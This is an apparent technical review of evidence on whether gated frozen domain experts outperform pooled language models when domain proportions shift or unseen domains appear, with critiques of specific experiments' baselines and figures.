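Different measures of robustness can favour different models. In the following example, the code expert has a loss of 1.50 on code and the prose expert has a loss of 3.00 on prose.

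| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on code | 1.60 | 2.05 | 3.20 |
| Loss on prose | 3.10 | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| Average loss, equal shares | 2.35 | 2.55 | 3.20 |
| Worst-domain loss | 3.10 | 3.05 | 3.20 |
| Largest excess over a domain's expert | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.70 |
| Spread across mixtures | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

Average loss is the right measure if the developer knows the test mixture, but it can hide a bad result on a rare domain. Choosing the model with the lowest worst-domain loss protects against any mixture, but here that means choosing model 2 because its loss is 0.05 lower on prose, even though its loss is 0.45 higher on code. The spread is the difference between a model's highest and lowest loss on any mixture. Model 3 has the smallest spread but the highest loss on both domains, so a small spread alone is weak evidence that a model is good.

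Measuring excess loss over each domain's expert accounts for prose being harder to predict than code. It also comes close to measuring what a developer loses by not knowing the mixture in advance. As the mixture varies, a fixed model's loss follows a straight line and the oracle's loss follows a concave curve, so the gap between them is largest at a pure domain. There, the oracle is a model trained on one domain, much like the expert. The excess can be negative because an expert's loss isn't a lower limit. On fiction, Kumaresan's pooled model had a loss of 2.083, lower than the fiction expert's 2.219.

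The worst mixture can differ between divergence and raw loss for the same reason. For model 2, raw loss is highest on pure prose, but if the experts are close to perfect, divergence is highest on pure code. The choice of measure doesn't affect which of two models is better on a given mixture, because the entropy of the data is the same for both and cancels. It matters when a developer, or an adversary during training, looks for the worst mixture. The true entropy of real text is unknown, so in practice excess loss over an expert has to be used in place of divergence.

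Koh and colleagues apply similar reasoning to accuracy. A model can do worse in a new region just because the task is harder there. For example, wheat grows more densely in some places, which makes individual wheat heads harder to detect. The model's score in the new region should therefore be compared with the score of a model trained on data from that region, not with its own score on its training regions. In the wheat dataset, a model trained on both old and new regions scored 63.3% on the new ones, and a model that had never seen them scored 49.6%, so 13.7 points of difference are due to the shift.

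Shift to an unseen domain needs its own measurement, but a developer can still calculate an excess by training another expert on the new domain and using it only for comparison, outside the system.

### What to hold equal

No single pooled model can match a gated system in total parameters, training data and training compute at once. Suppose three experts have N parameters each and train on D tokens each, and the pooled model has 3N parameters and trains on all 3D tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the experts take 3ND units and the pooled model takes 9ND. Training the gate on the same 3D tokens adds about 3ND, because the frozen experts only have to be run, which takes about a third as much compute as training them. The gated system therefore takes about 6ND in total, and a pooled model with the same total parameters and data gets about 50% more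 training compute.

Kumaresan instead matched training compute, training the pooled model for 6,000 steps and three experts of the same size for 2,000 steps each. The gated system therefore had about three times the parameters and inference compute. Cortes and colleagues avoided this difference by matching total parameters. When a gate runs only some of its experts, a comparison should include both the total number of parameters and the number active per token.

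Parameter counts also need checking. Cortes and colleagues report that each small expert has 6.5 million parameters and an embedding dimension of 256. But they used GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens, so the input embedding table alone would have 12.9 million parameters. Either the parameter count or the embedding dimension must be wrong. If the parameter count is wrong, the gated system was more than twice as large as the pooled model.

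Both systems should train on the same documents, the same number of times. A difference in data is easy to miss if the experts are existing models and only the pooled model is new. The gate's training sample also counts as data. If it mixes domains in the same proportions as the test set, the gate can learn those proportions, so the pooled model should get a short fine-tuning run on the same sample. In a test of unseen-domain shift, neither system can use text from the test domain for training or tuning. Tuning the gate on even a few hundred examples from that domain would turn the comparison into a test of adaptation.

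The number of attempts also matters. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) gave every algorithm 20 random choices of settings and repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 45,900 networks in total. Failed runs should stay in the average. Kumaresan's headline improvement of 21.76% for the experts in three languages and code leaves out the run where the gate sent Yoruba text to the Tamil expert. Including that run lowers the mean to 16.55%.

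### Baselines and the explanations they test

A gated system can beat a pooled model for reasons unrelated to combining domain experts. Each baseline below tests a different explanation.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Pooled model with the same total parameters | The gated system wins because it is larger |
| Larger pooled model | The first pooled model was too small for all the domains |
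| Oracle pooled model | The pooled model had the wrong training proportions |
| Jointly trained mixture-of-experts | Any network with a router would do as well |
| Ensemble of experts trained on random splits | Averaging several models helps, whatever they trained on |
| Weight averaging | One merged network would do as well at a fraction of the inference compute |
| Pooled model trained for the worst domain | The training objective makes the difference, not the gate |

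The ensemble on random splits is especially useful because it differs from the domain experts only in how the data is divided. The developer shuffles the pooled data, divides it into as many parts as there are domains, and trains one expert on each part. If this ensemble does as well as the domain experts, dividing the data by domain did not help.

Using a larger pooled model can reverse the conclusion about which approach performs better. Kumaresan's gated system improved on the best single expert by 7.72%, while a pooled model with 3.5 times as many parameters as one expert improved on that same baseline by 10.87%. He presents the gated system mainly as a way for contributors to cooperate without sharing their data.

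The best single expert is a poor baseline because it was never meant to handle the other domains. Comparing against it can also make a worse system look better. When Kumaresan started his experts from mismatched checkpoints, the gated system's loss rose from 2.015 to 2.036, but its improvement over the best expert rose from 3.6% to 5.6% because that expert had worsened even more.

Cortes and colleagues included larger and oracle pooled models in their counting experiment and a jointly trained mixture-of-experts in their small language experiment. But they trained the gate for the worst mixture and the pooled models for average loss, so some of the gate's advantage could come from its objective. Only the last baseline in the table would show how much.

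### Training a pooled model for the worst domain

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains one model to minimise its highest loss on any group in the training data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) increase the weight of groups with high losses during training, as the adversary does for a robust gate. They found that this often fails in large networks. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any group, so reweighting the groups changes very little.

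Sagawa and colleagues trained models to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. When the models were trained to convergence in the standard way, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With early stopping, group DRO scored 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%, though group DRO's average accuracy was lower, at 91.8% compared with 94.6%. A group DRO baseline without early stopping or some other strong regularisation could therefore make the pooled model look much less robust than it could be. The problem is probably less serious for language models that see each text only once, because they seldom fit their training data perfectly.

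Group DRO, too, mainly helps with mixture shift. On the ten WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues found a clear benefit only for online comments, where the proportions of demographic groups shift. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the other datasets, all of which involve at least some unseen domains, group DRO did no better than ordinary training and often did worse.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) use group DRO only to choose how much of each domain to include in the training data. They train a small reference model on default proportions, then train a second small model with an adversary that raises the weight of domains where the second model's loss exceeds the reference model's. Subtracting the reference loss stops the adversary from concentrating on text that is simply hard to predict. They average the adversary's weights over the run and use these averages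 as the domain proportions for training a full-sized model.

With two 280-million-parameter models, this method raised the share of general web text in a 22-domain dataset from 11% to 61%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new proportions had a lower loss on every domain than one trained on the default proportions, even on domains whose shares had shrunk. It also matched that model's accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks in 2.6 times fewer steps. The search took 8% of the compute of the full-sized run. A pooled model with default proportions can therefore be a weak baseline. However, the chosen proportions are not unique, since a search with a 1-billion-parameter proxy model gave more weight to a different web dataset.

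MixMax (Thudi and Maddison, ICLR 2025) looks for the mixture of domains at the highest point of the concave oracle curve. Thudi and Maddison prove that, for models that can represent any function, training on this mixture gives the lowest worst-domain loss. To find the mixture, they train one model per domain and estimate how the best achievable loss changes with the mixture weights. The developer can then train a pooled model on that mixture or use the same weights to combine the existing models by the distribution-weighted rule. MixMax is well suited to comparing these two options because both have the same objective.

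Its main tests used small transformers on artificial sequences and decision trees on tabular data, so it is less well tested on language than DoReMi. It also targets raw loss, so a domain that is inherently hard to predict can dominate the mixture. Such a domain can also dominate the adversary weights in Cortes and colleagues' gate training.

### Leave-one-domain-out testing

To measure performance on unseen domains, a developer usually leaves out each domain in turn, trains on the others and tests on the one left out. With *p* domains, the developer must retrain the pooled model *p* times. The developer can reuse the experts by removing the one for the test domain, but must retrain the gate without any text from that domain.

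The developer also needs data for choosing settings such as the learning rate, the size of the gate and when to stop training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz showed in 2020 that this choice can matter more than the training algorithm. Their benchmark, DomainBed, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. One was ordinary training on the pooled data, and the others were designed for several domains. The table gives average accuracy on the test domains.

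| Validation data | Ordinary pooled training | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from all training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under the same model-selection method, but changing the method moved ordinary training's average by up to five points. Most of that change came from one artificial dataset of coloured digits. Without it, ordinary training averages 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7% under the three methods. A two-point difference is still large enough to make one system wrongly appear better if only that system is tuned on the test domain.

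Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings. They don't regard tuning on the test domain as valid, and when they did so for comparison, they allowed each algorithm only 20 checks on that domain and no early stopping. The same rule should apply to the gate, because its settings are part of the gated system.

In WILDS, Koh and colleagues instead chose settings on domains that appeared in neither the training nor the test data. In the animal recognition task, the training, validation and test photographs came from different cameras. This imitates the shift without revealing the test domains, but it uses up data. A gated system needs at least two domains to train its experts, one for validation and one for testing, so the three domains of Cortes and colleagues would not be enough.

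### How these benchmarks have aged

Both benchmarks remain in use. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that earlier progress came largely from inconsistent testing. *ODP-Bench* (2025) provides 1,444 trained models for predicting performance under shift, many of them trained on WILDS datasets or with one domain left out. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still reports results for each left-out domain on four DomainBed datasets. The finding that ordinary training is as good as any other method is now less well supported, at least with newer networks. On one of those four datasets, a jointly trained mixture-of-experts averaged 87.3%, compared with 83.8% for ordinary training.

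*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a test domain stops being unseen once researchers have evaluated on it many times. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several left-out domains at once, because it is harder to tune a model to all of them than to one. In its experiments, adding test domains reduced the advantage gained from tuning on test data.

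Pretraining is a bigger problem for language models. If the experts start from a model that has already read legal contracts, leaving out the contract expert doesn't make contracts an unseen domain. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the domains in standard image benchmarks are not well separated, and suggests that large pretrained models may do well on these benchmarks partly because similar images were in their training data. The cleanest test would exclude the domain from the starting model's training data as well. If that is too expensive, both systems should at least start from the same checkpoint, and the developer should report that checkpoint's loss on the test domain before any further training.

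Leaving out whole datasets can still reveal failures in systems built on large pretrained models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used this method to test classifiers that detect malicious prompts and found an 8.4-point gap in accuracy for one built on Llama 3.1 8B. Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on the left-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

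## Results when known domains appear in new proportions

Few experiments compare gated frozen experts with a pooled model trained on the same domains, and fewer also vary the proportions of those domains in the test data. The most direct ones come from Cortes and colleagues, whose gated system had a lower loss than the pooled model on every text mixture they tried. The advantage is probably real, but their explanation, interference between domains inside the pooled model, fits their own numbers poorly.

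### Counting up and counting down

Cortes and colleagues began with the artificial task in which one domain counts up and the other counts down. They trained each expert on about 51,000 sequences, then compared the gated system with pooled models of two sizes, one with about as many parameters as the gated system and one with about 1.5 times as many. They varied the upward domain's share of the test data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, with five runs for each result.

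The gated system beat both sizes of pooled model trained on equal shares on every test mixture. Oracle pooled models did better than the gated system when one domain dominated. When both domains had shares between about 30% and 70%, the gated system beat even the larger oracle model.

Perfect models would give a different result. The table shows the loss per number for two perfect experts with constant equal weights and for a perfect oracle.

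| Share of the rarer domain | Perfect experts, equal weights (nats) | Perfect oracle pooled model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.530 | 0.461 |
| 10% | 0.530 | 0.493 |
| 30% | 0.530 | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.530 | 0.530 |

No correctly normalised model can have a lower loss than the perfect oracle, so the gate's lower loss near equal shares means that the real oracles had learned the task badly. The oracles' lower loss at the ends is expected, because the gate's weights still allow for a domain that no longer appears.

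The pooled models may also have trained on only about half as many examples of each domain as that domain's expert did. At 64 sequences per step, their 800 training steps cover about 51,000 sequences, which is the size of one expert's whole training set but only half of the 102,000 sequences in the pooled set. The gap would be smaller if the pooled models used larger batches.

In two further versions of the task, Cortes and colleagues made the domains overlap by replacing half, then three quarters, of the upward domain with downward sequences. The gate still did better on most mixtures. This is weaker support for the interference argument than it seems, because the expert for the mixed domain now has contradictory training data too. Suppose that expert ignores context, as a badly trained pooled model might, while the downward expert is perfect. On the half-and-half domain, a gate with equal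 weights has a loss of 0.53 nats per number on downward sequences and 1.15 on upward ones. Its average is 0.84, compared with 1.08 for a pooled model that ignores context. The gate does better because one of its experts was trained on only one rule, but a pooled model that had learned to compare neighbouring numbers would still beat it.

### Three text domains at 20 million parameters

For the first test on real text, Cortes and colleagues trained three small experts on Wikipedia, code and educational web pages, with 80,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. The pooled model had 19.8 million parameters, to match the gated system's total of about 20 million. They also trained a mixture-of-experts model of the same size from scratch, with shared attention layers and three feed-forward experts. The table gives the loss per token with standard deviations over five runs. The runs differ in random starting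 weights in the middle column and in data splits in the right-hand column.

| Model | Different starting weights | Different data splits |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia expert | 5.122 ± 0.005 | 5.118 ± 0.011 |
| Code expert | 4.722 ± 0.045 | 5.267 ± 0.788 |
| Web expert | 5.623 ± 0.004 | 5.623 ± 0.006 |
| Average of the three experts | 5.156 | 5.336 |
| Pooled model | 5.133 ± 0.010 | 5.306 ± 0.257 |
| Jointly trained mixture-of-experts | 5.080 ± 0.009 | 5.245 ± 0.269 |
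| Gated system | 4.994 ± 0.013 | 5.087 ± 0.141 |

With fixed data, the gated system beats the pooled model by 0.139 nats, or about 13% in perplexity. That is more than ten times either model's standard deviation, so chance differences between runs can't explain it.

A difference in size probably doesn't explain the result either, although the reported figures for the experts are inconsistent. A network with 6.5 million parameters and separate tables for input and output tokens would have an embedding dimension of about 64, not the reported 256. The same calculation gives the right total for the pooled model at its reported dimension of 184. Most likely, then, the experts' reported dimension is wrong and the two systems were about the same size.

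### Where the lead comes from

The expert rows are the best clue, but Cortes and colleagues don't say which data they tested the experts on. They almost certainly tested each expert on its own domain. If the code expert had scored 4.722 on equal parts of all three domains, a gate that always weighted the experts equally would have scored at most 4.731, far better than the trained gate.

If each expert's score is for its own domain, a gate that always picked the matching expert would have a loss of 5.156 on equal shares, slightly worse than the pooled model's 5.133. The gated system's loss is 0.162 nats lower than that gate's, so sending each text to the expert for its domain is not enough to explain why the gated system beats the pooled model.

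Interference may still have reduced the pooled model's performance. The pooled model was three times the size of each expert, and a network of that size trained only on Wikipedia might have done better on Wikipedia. But the gated system contained only the smaller experts, so its advantage has to come from them.

This result is harder to explain because the gate works on whole texts. It averages the experts' probabilities for a complete text, so the gated system can at best equal the best expert on that text. It could reach 4.994 only if another domain's expert predicted many texts better than their own domain's expert did, reducing the loss by an average of about 21 nats per 128-token sequence. Some of this is plausible, because many educational web pages resemble encyclopedia articles and some code files consist largely of comments, but 21 nats is a lot for an average over all texts.

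Alternatively, the code may have averaged the experts' predictions word by word, whereas the published algorithm averages them over complete texts. The gated system could then beat every expert on the same text, because averaging several models cancels some of their errors. These gains can be large for poorly trained networks. The expert scores may also come from different test files. An ensemble of experts trained on random thirds of the data would help separate these explanations, but Cortes and colleagues didn't include one.

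If the system did follow the published algorithm, the gate's minimax training, like the Jensen-Shannon penalty, explains at most a small part of the lead over the pooled model. An equal-weight average of the three experts gives every text at least a third of the probability that any other gate gives it, so its loss is at most log 3 nats higher per text, or 0.0086 per token. Without any gate training, the system would have scored 5.003 or better, at least 0.130 ahead of the pooled model.

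The runs with different data splits provide some evidence that choosing among experts helps. Cortes and colleagues credit the gate with reducing the variation from 0.788 for the code expert to 0.141 for the gated system. Much of that reduction is dilution, since code makes up a third of the test data and 0.788 / 3 is 0.263. The pooled model's variation of 0.257 is about what dilution alone would produce. But the gated system's variation is about half that, which suggests that the gate could use another expert for unusual code files. This is robustness to change within a domain more than to a change in proportions.

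### Seven test mixtures

Cortes and colleagues then tested both trained systems on seven mixtures of the same three domains.

| Wikipedia | Code | Web | Pooled model | Gated system | Gate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5.298 | 5.117 | 0.181 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5.363 | 5.187 | 0.176 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5.042 | 4.890 | 0.152 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5.133 | 4.994 | 0.139 |
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5.226 | 5.099 | 0.127 |
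| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5.190 | 5.068 | 0.122 |
| 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5.279 | 5.181 | 0.098 |

The gate has a lower loss than the pooled model on all seven mixtures, and Cortes and colleagues conclude that it is more robust to changes in the mixture. However, its loss varies almost as much across those mixtures as the pooled model's does, with a spread of 0.297 nats compared with 0.321.

Even these spreads are unreliable, because the four mixtures in which code's share isn't one third probably used different code files. Across the other three mixtures, the gate's loss varies slightly more than the pooled model's (0.209 nats versus 0.184).

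The lead is still meaningful, but it shrinks from about 0.18 nats when code makes up a sixth of the data to 0.11 when code makes up half. It is concentrated on Wikipedia and web text, which are similar enough for each to benefit from the other's expert. This pattern fits selection or averaging among experts better than interference between code and prose. If interference were holding the pooled model back, separating code from prose should help with code as well.

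It also limits how far the result extends to larger shifts. For the software firm whose inputs are 80% code, extrapolating the published leads gives an advantage of only about 0.05 nats. Separate losses on the three domains would have settled this and shown each system's loss on its worst domain, which the gate is trained to reduce.

### Three large experts against a 4.9-billion-parameter model

Cortes and colleagues repeated the comparison with three experts of about 1.6 billion parameters each. The gated system had a loss of 4.734 ± 0.006, compared with 4.829 ± 0.012 for a pooled model with 4.9 billion parameters. The difference of 0.095 nats is again much larger than the variation between runs. They say this confirms that their framework scales to very large language models.

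The losses are far too high for models of that size. The large pooled model has about 250 times as many parameters as the small one, but its loss is only 0.30 nats lower. For comparison, Kumaresan started from a 410-million-parameter model that had completed 7% of its pretraining, and its average loss on code, science and fiction was already 2.65. The texts and tokenizers differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of two nats.

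The most likely cause is too little training. The small experiment used about 31 million tokens, and Cortes and colleagues don't give a figure for the large one. If they used the same data, the pooled model had about 160 parameters for every training token. A network that large can't make good use of so little text, and splitting it into three smaller networks could help for reasons unrelated to domains. The large experiment shows that a gate of 2.5 million parameters can combine billion-parameter experts without becoming unstable, but it provides little evidence about which approach works better when both systems are well trained.

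### A near tie from a pretrained start

Kumaresan's experiments comparing gating with pooled training are closer to how a developer would work, because every model starts from a partly pretrained network. In the main experiment, he trained copies of the 410-million-parameter model on Python code, science questions with supporting text, and fiction, and compared them with a pooled model trained on equal parts of all three with the same total compute.

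| Model | Code | Science | Fiction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.087 | 2.892 | 2.974 | 2.651 |
| Code expert | 1.879 | 2.909 | 2.977 | 2.588 |
| Science expert | 2.174 | 2.557 | 3.061 | 2.597 |
| Fiction expert | 2.102 | 2.890 | 2.219 | 2.404 |
| Average of the experts' parameters | 2.014 | 2.732 | 2.711 | 2.486 |
| Pooled model | 1.964 | 2.639 | 2.083 | 2.229 |
| Gated system | 1.879 | 2.557 | 2.219 | 2.218 |

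The gated system matches the right expert on every domain, so a better gate would help very little. Even so, its average lead over the pooled model is only 0.011 nats, and at one billion parameters it is 0.007 nats. The lead is larger, at 0.044 nats, with medical, legal and patent text, where the experts moved further from the starting model, but that comparison uses a single pooled run.

The near tie hides large differences between domains. The gated system is better by 0.085 nats on code and 0.082 on science, but worse by 0.136 on fiction. If fiction makes up a share *s* of the data and code and science share the rest equally, the two systems have the same loss when

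0.084 (1 − s) = 0.136 s,

which gives the 38% crossover mentioned earlier. The split between code and science barely matters, since the crossover stays between 37.7% and 38.5% for any split. The equal-share test, with fiction at 33%, is therefore close to the point where the ranking reverses. At 80% code and 10% each of the others, the gated system leads by 0.063 nats. At 80% fiction, the pooled model leads by 0.092.

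Science is the hardest domain for both systems, and the gated system does better on it, so it is the better choice here for a developer who wants the lowest worst-domain loss. The pooled model is the better choice for a developer who expects mostly fiction.

Kumaresan attributes the pooled model's result on fiction to regularisation from the other domains. This is plausible, because the code expert was no better at fiction than the starting model, and the science expert was worse. Mixing in other text may have kept the pooled model from fitting its fiction sample too closely. If so, better regularisation of the fiction expert could recover some of the loss and move the crossover.

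Training settings also matter more than the average lead. When Kumaresan doubled the learning rate for one expert, the gated system's loss fell from 2.219 to 2.158, about six times its lead over the pooled model. Training the experts without frozen layers instead lowered it to 2.199. He reports no similar search for the pooled model. Results vary very little between random seeds, but that doesn't show how well either system could do with better settings.

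The lower loss didn't lead to higher scores on standard benchmarks either. At one billion parameters, the starting model averaged 50.6% across five benchmarks, the gated system 49.6% and the pooled model 49.3%. With only 500 questions per benchmark, these differences are too small to rank the systems.

Kumaresan's larger pooled model had 1.4 billion parameters, compared with the gated system's 1.2 billion. Its average loss was 2.143, which was 0.075 nats lower than the gated system's. Cortes and colleagues, who also matched total parameters, found the opposite. However, the larger model had advantages besides its size, because it began from a larger pretrained network and took about 3.5 times as much compute to train as the smaller pooled model.

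### Equal weights and low-rank adapters

Giving the three experts equal weights on every word produced a loss of 2.432, worse than the fiction expert alone. Kumaresan concludes that the gate has to be trained. His conclusion holds when the alternative is fixed weights on each word, especially if the system averages logits as his does, but it doesn't hold for every untrained gate.

On his 512-token sequences, weighting the experts by a Bayes posterior that starts from equal weights would give a loss at most 0.002 nats per token higher than that of the matching experts. The average loss would be at most 2.220, slightly lower than the pooled model's and nearly as low as the trained gate's.

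The result for low-rank adapters is also narrower than it first appears. With the smallest adapters, of rank 8, the gated system beat the best expert by only 0.3%. With rank 64, it was 14% worse than the best expert, and the experts themselves were about 20% worse than the starting model on their own domains. A gate cannot recover skills that none of its experts has, but an adapter that makes a model worse on the domain it was trained on has probably been trained badly, and the only other learning rate Kumaresan tried was even higher.

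Gating adapters can work in other settings, such as *EKT-Router* (2026), a vision-language system for embodied tasks in which a learned router chooses among several frozen adapters. The full system scored 60.2, compared with 54.1 without the router and 52.4 when adapters were chosen at random. Training the adapters and the router together lowered the score to 57.1, because the router's targets kept changing as the adapters did. This result supports freezing the experts once they perform well, but the experiment didn't compare them with a pooled model.

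### Predicting the gain from expert divergence

Kumaresan proposes a formula for estimating the benefit of gating before training the gate. He defines an expert's divergence as the percentage by which it lowers the starting model's loss on its own domain. The formula is

gain = 0.82 × mean divergence − 2.72,

with both quantities in percent. It explains 86% of the variation in six experiments. The gain is the improvement over the best single expert, so even a perfect prediction wouldn't tell a developer whether gating beats retraining.

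The slope is also uncertain with only six points, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.35 to 1.28. Without the experiment on three languages and code, the slope drops to 0.51. If that experiment is kept but its gain includes the failed Yoruba run, the slope is 0.63.

Much of the relationship follows from arithmetic. Suppose there are *N* domains, and each expert lowers the loss on its own domain by *d* percent and leaves the loss on the others unchanged. A perfect gate then lowers the average loss by *d* percent, while any single expert lowers it by only *d*/*N* percent. The gain over the best expert is therefore roughly *d*(1 − 1/*N*) percent, a formula with no fitted parameters.

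| Experiment | Experts | Mean divergence | Actual gain | Fitted formula | d(1 − 1/N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 2 | 3.2% | 1.1% | −0.1% | 1.6% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 8.7% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 3 | 15.3% | 7.5% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 3 | 15.7% | 7.7% | 10.1% | 10.4% |
| Medical, legal and patent text | 3 | 18.5% | 10.2% | 12.4% | 12.3% |
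| Three languages and code | 4 | 25.7% | 21.8% | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Ten languages and ten other domains | 20 | 15.7% | 16.7% | 10.1% | 14.9% |

Kumaresan didn't use the last experiment to fit the formula, and the formula underestimates the gain in that experiment by 6.6 points. The arithmetic rule is off by only 1.8 points because it accounts for the number of domains. He compares the gated system with retraining only in the three cases where he trained a pooled model of the same size. The gated system led by 0.3% to 1.8% in those cases, which are too few to fit any relationship.

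### Branch-Train-MiX and the value of a good selector

The results of Sukhbaatar and colleagues are from 2024 and use models built from Llama-2 7B, which is far behind current models. They are still useful because the pooled model had exactly the same training data as the separately trained experts and the final combined network. The table groups twelve tests by skill. Its third column gives the scores of frozen experts whose predictions are combined, with two models chosen for each input by how similar its words are to each expert's training data. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the score a selector would get by picking the best of the four frozen models for each group.

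| Skill | Pooled model | Frozen experts, word similarity | Branch-Train-MiX | Frozen experts, ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18.3 | 21.5 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 25.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 | 36.0 |
| World knowledge | 39.6 | 26.9 | 41.0 | 39.5 |
| Reasoning | 63.3 | 61.2 | 63.5 | 63.3 |
| General exam (MMLU) | 49.8 | 44.3 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Average of all twelve tests | 44.5 | 43.4 | 47.9 | 48.1 |

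Branch-Train-MiX beats the pooled model on all five groups, so it would also do better on any mixture of them. The frozen experts with the simple selector do slightly worse than the pooled model on average, but how they compare depends heavily on the workload. On a mixture of programming and world knowledge, they beat the pooled model only if programming makes up more than about 54%.

The unmodified Llama-2, one of the four models, scored 37.4 on world knowledge, more than ten points above the combined system, so the selector must often have chosen the wrong models. An ideal choice would have raised the average to 48.1, with one active model of the pooled model's size. This figure is slightly optimistic because it uses the test scores to pick the mathematics expert for the general exam. Using the unmodified Llama-2 for that exam still gives an average of about 47.7.

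These scores are better evidence of interference than any result from Cortes and colleagues. The pooled model was the same size as the mathematics expert and saw the same mathematical text, but it scored 11 points lower. The cause seems to be limited capacity, because a mixture-of-experts that Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained jointly on the same data, with more parameters and no separate expert training, scored 28.1 on mathematics and 46.3 on average.

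Comparing Branch-Train-MiX with the pooled model is also complicated by its extra capacity, since it uses 11.1 billion parameters per token and the pooled model uses about 7 billion. The jointly trained mixture-of-experts model, which had slightly more compute than Branch-Train-MiX, scored 47.3, only 0.6 points lower, so most of the advantage over the pooled model doesn't depend on training the experts separately. Separate training did use the hardware more efficiently. Branch-Train-MiX processed 533 billion tokens in 926 GPU-days, while the jointly trained model processed 252 billion in 1,007.

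### Later matched comparisons

Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024) made a larger and more careful comparison in *No Need to Talk*, matching both training and inference compute. They divided web text among as many as 32 experts, using small router models to group similar documents instead of using labelled domains. Each expert had the same architecture as the pooled model and was trained only on its own part of the data. At inference, the routers used the first 256 tokens of each 1,024-token sequence to select one expert.

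With experts of 1.3 billion parameters, the system's perplexity was up to almost 18% lower than the pooled model's, a difference of about 0.2 nats per token. The system used less than 1% more compute in training and less than 3% more at inference. Its advantage grew with the number of experts. In another comparison, a system of 32 experts with 335 million parameters each had a perplexity of 9.07, compared with 9.11 for a pooled model of 1.3 billion parameters that needed three times as much compute to run.

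The main qualification is that the thirty-two experts, at 1.3 billion parameters each, total about 42 billion parameters, all of which a server has to store. A pooled model of 42 billion parameters would probably perform better than the experts, but it would take far more compute to run. The losses are low enough that undertraining is a much smaller concern than in the experiments of Cortes and colleagues.

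Filippova and colleagues tested on text with the same proportions as the training data, so they didn't measure the effect of mixture shift directly. But they found that every expert contributed to the improvement, not just a few dominant ones, so the lead should survive a change in proportions. Their result is therefore the best available reason to expect gating to hold up under mixture shift when the constraint is inference compute rather than memory.

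Other recent work leaves out the pooled model. In *BTS*, Zhang, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) trained 2.7-billion-parameter experts on code, mathematics and several languages, using 200 billion tokens for each expert. They then froze the experts and connected their layers with small trained modules. This system had the best average score among several ways of combining models. The baselines they list don't include a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on all 600 billion tokens, which would have been the natural pooled baseline.

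Even with near-perfect routing, performance still depends on the mix of domains. *Multi-Expert Routing for Multi-Domain Low-Resource OCR* (2026) describes three experts for reading Manchu documents and a router that sent 147 of 148 test pages to the right one. The system misread 0.30% of characters in regular script, 1.57% in official memorials and 4.83% in running script, the same as when the domain labels were known. With equal amounts of each, the overall error rate would be 2.2%. In an archive with 80% running script and 10% each of the others, it would be 4.1%, and reducing it would require a better running-script expert.

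## Results on domains no expert was trained on

The guarantees for mixtures of known domains don't apply to inputs from a domain that no expert was trained on. Performance then depends on how well the existing experts predict the new text and whether the gate favours the best of them. Frozen experts have clearly beaten a pooled model on new kinds of English text, many of them close to a training domain, but in a later test they did worse than a pooled model on most of the new languages.

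### Blending, falling back and choosing wrongly

Suppose the system with experts for prose, code and web text receives a legal contract. Blending helps if different experts predict different words well. For example, the prose expert might give one word of the contract a probability of 0.40 and another 0.02, while the web expert gives them 0.02 and 0.40. Either expert alone has a total loss of 4.83 nats on the two words. A gate that weights these two experts equally on every word gives each word a probability of 0.21, for a total loss of 3.12 nats.

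A Bayes posterior, which weights the experts by how well they have predicted the text so far, does no better here. After the first word it gives the prose expert a weight of 0.95, just as the web expert becomes the better one, and its total loss is also 4.83. It does have the advantage that, with equal starting weights, its loss stays within log *p* nats of the best expert's, even on a text from a new domain, but that loss can still be high if the best expert is poor.

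Including a general model among the experts removes much of that risk. With the starting model as a fourth expert, the Bayes posterior's total loss on any text is at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, above the starting model's. Over 1,000 tokens that is 0.0014 nats per token, so the system can't do noticeably worse than the starting model on a long text, however unfamiliar. This requires storing and running one more model. A developer could add a pooled model instead, but would then have to train it as well as the experts.

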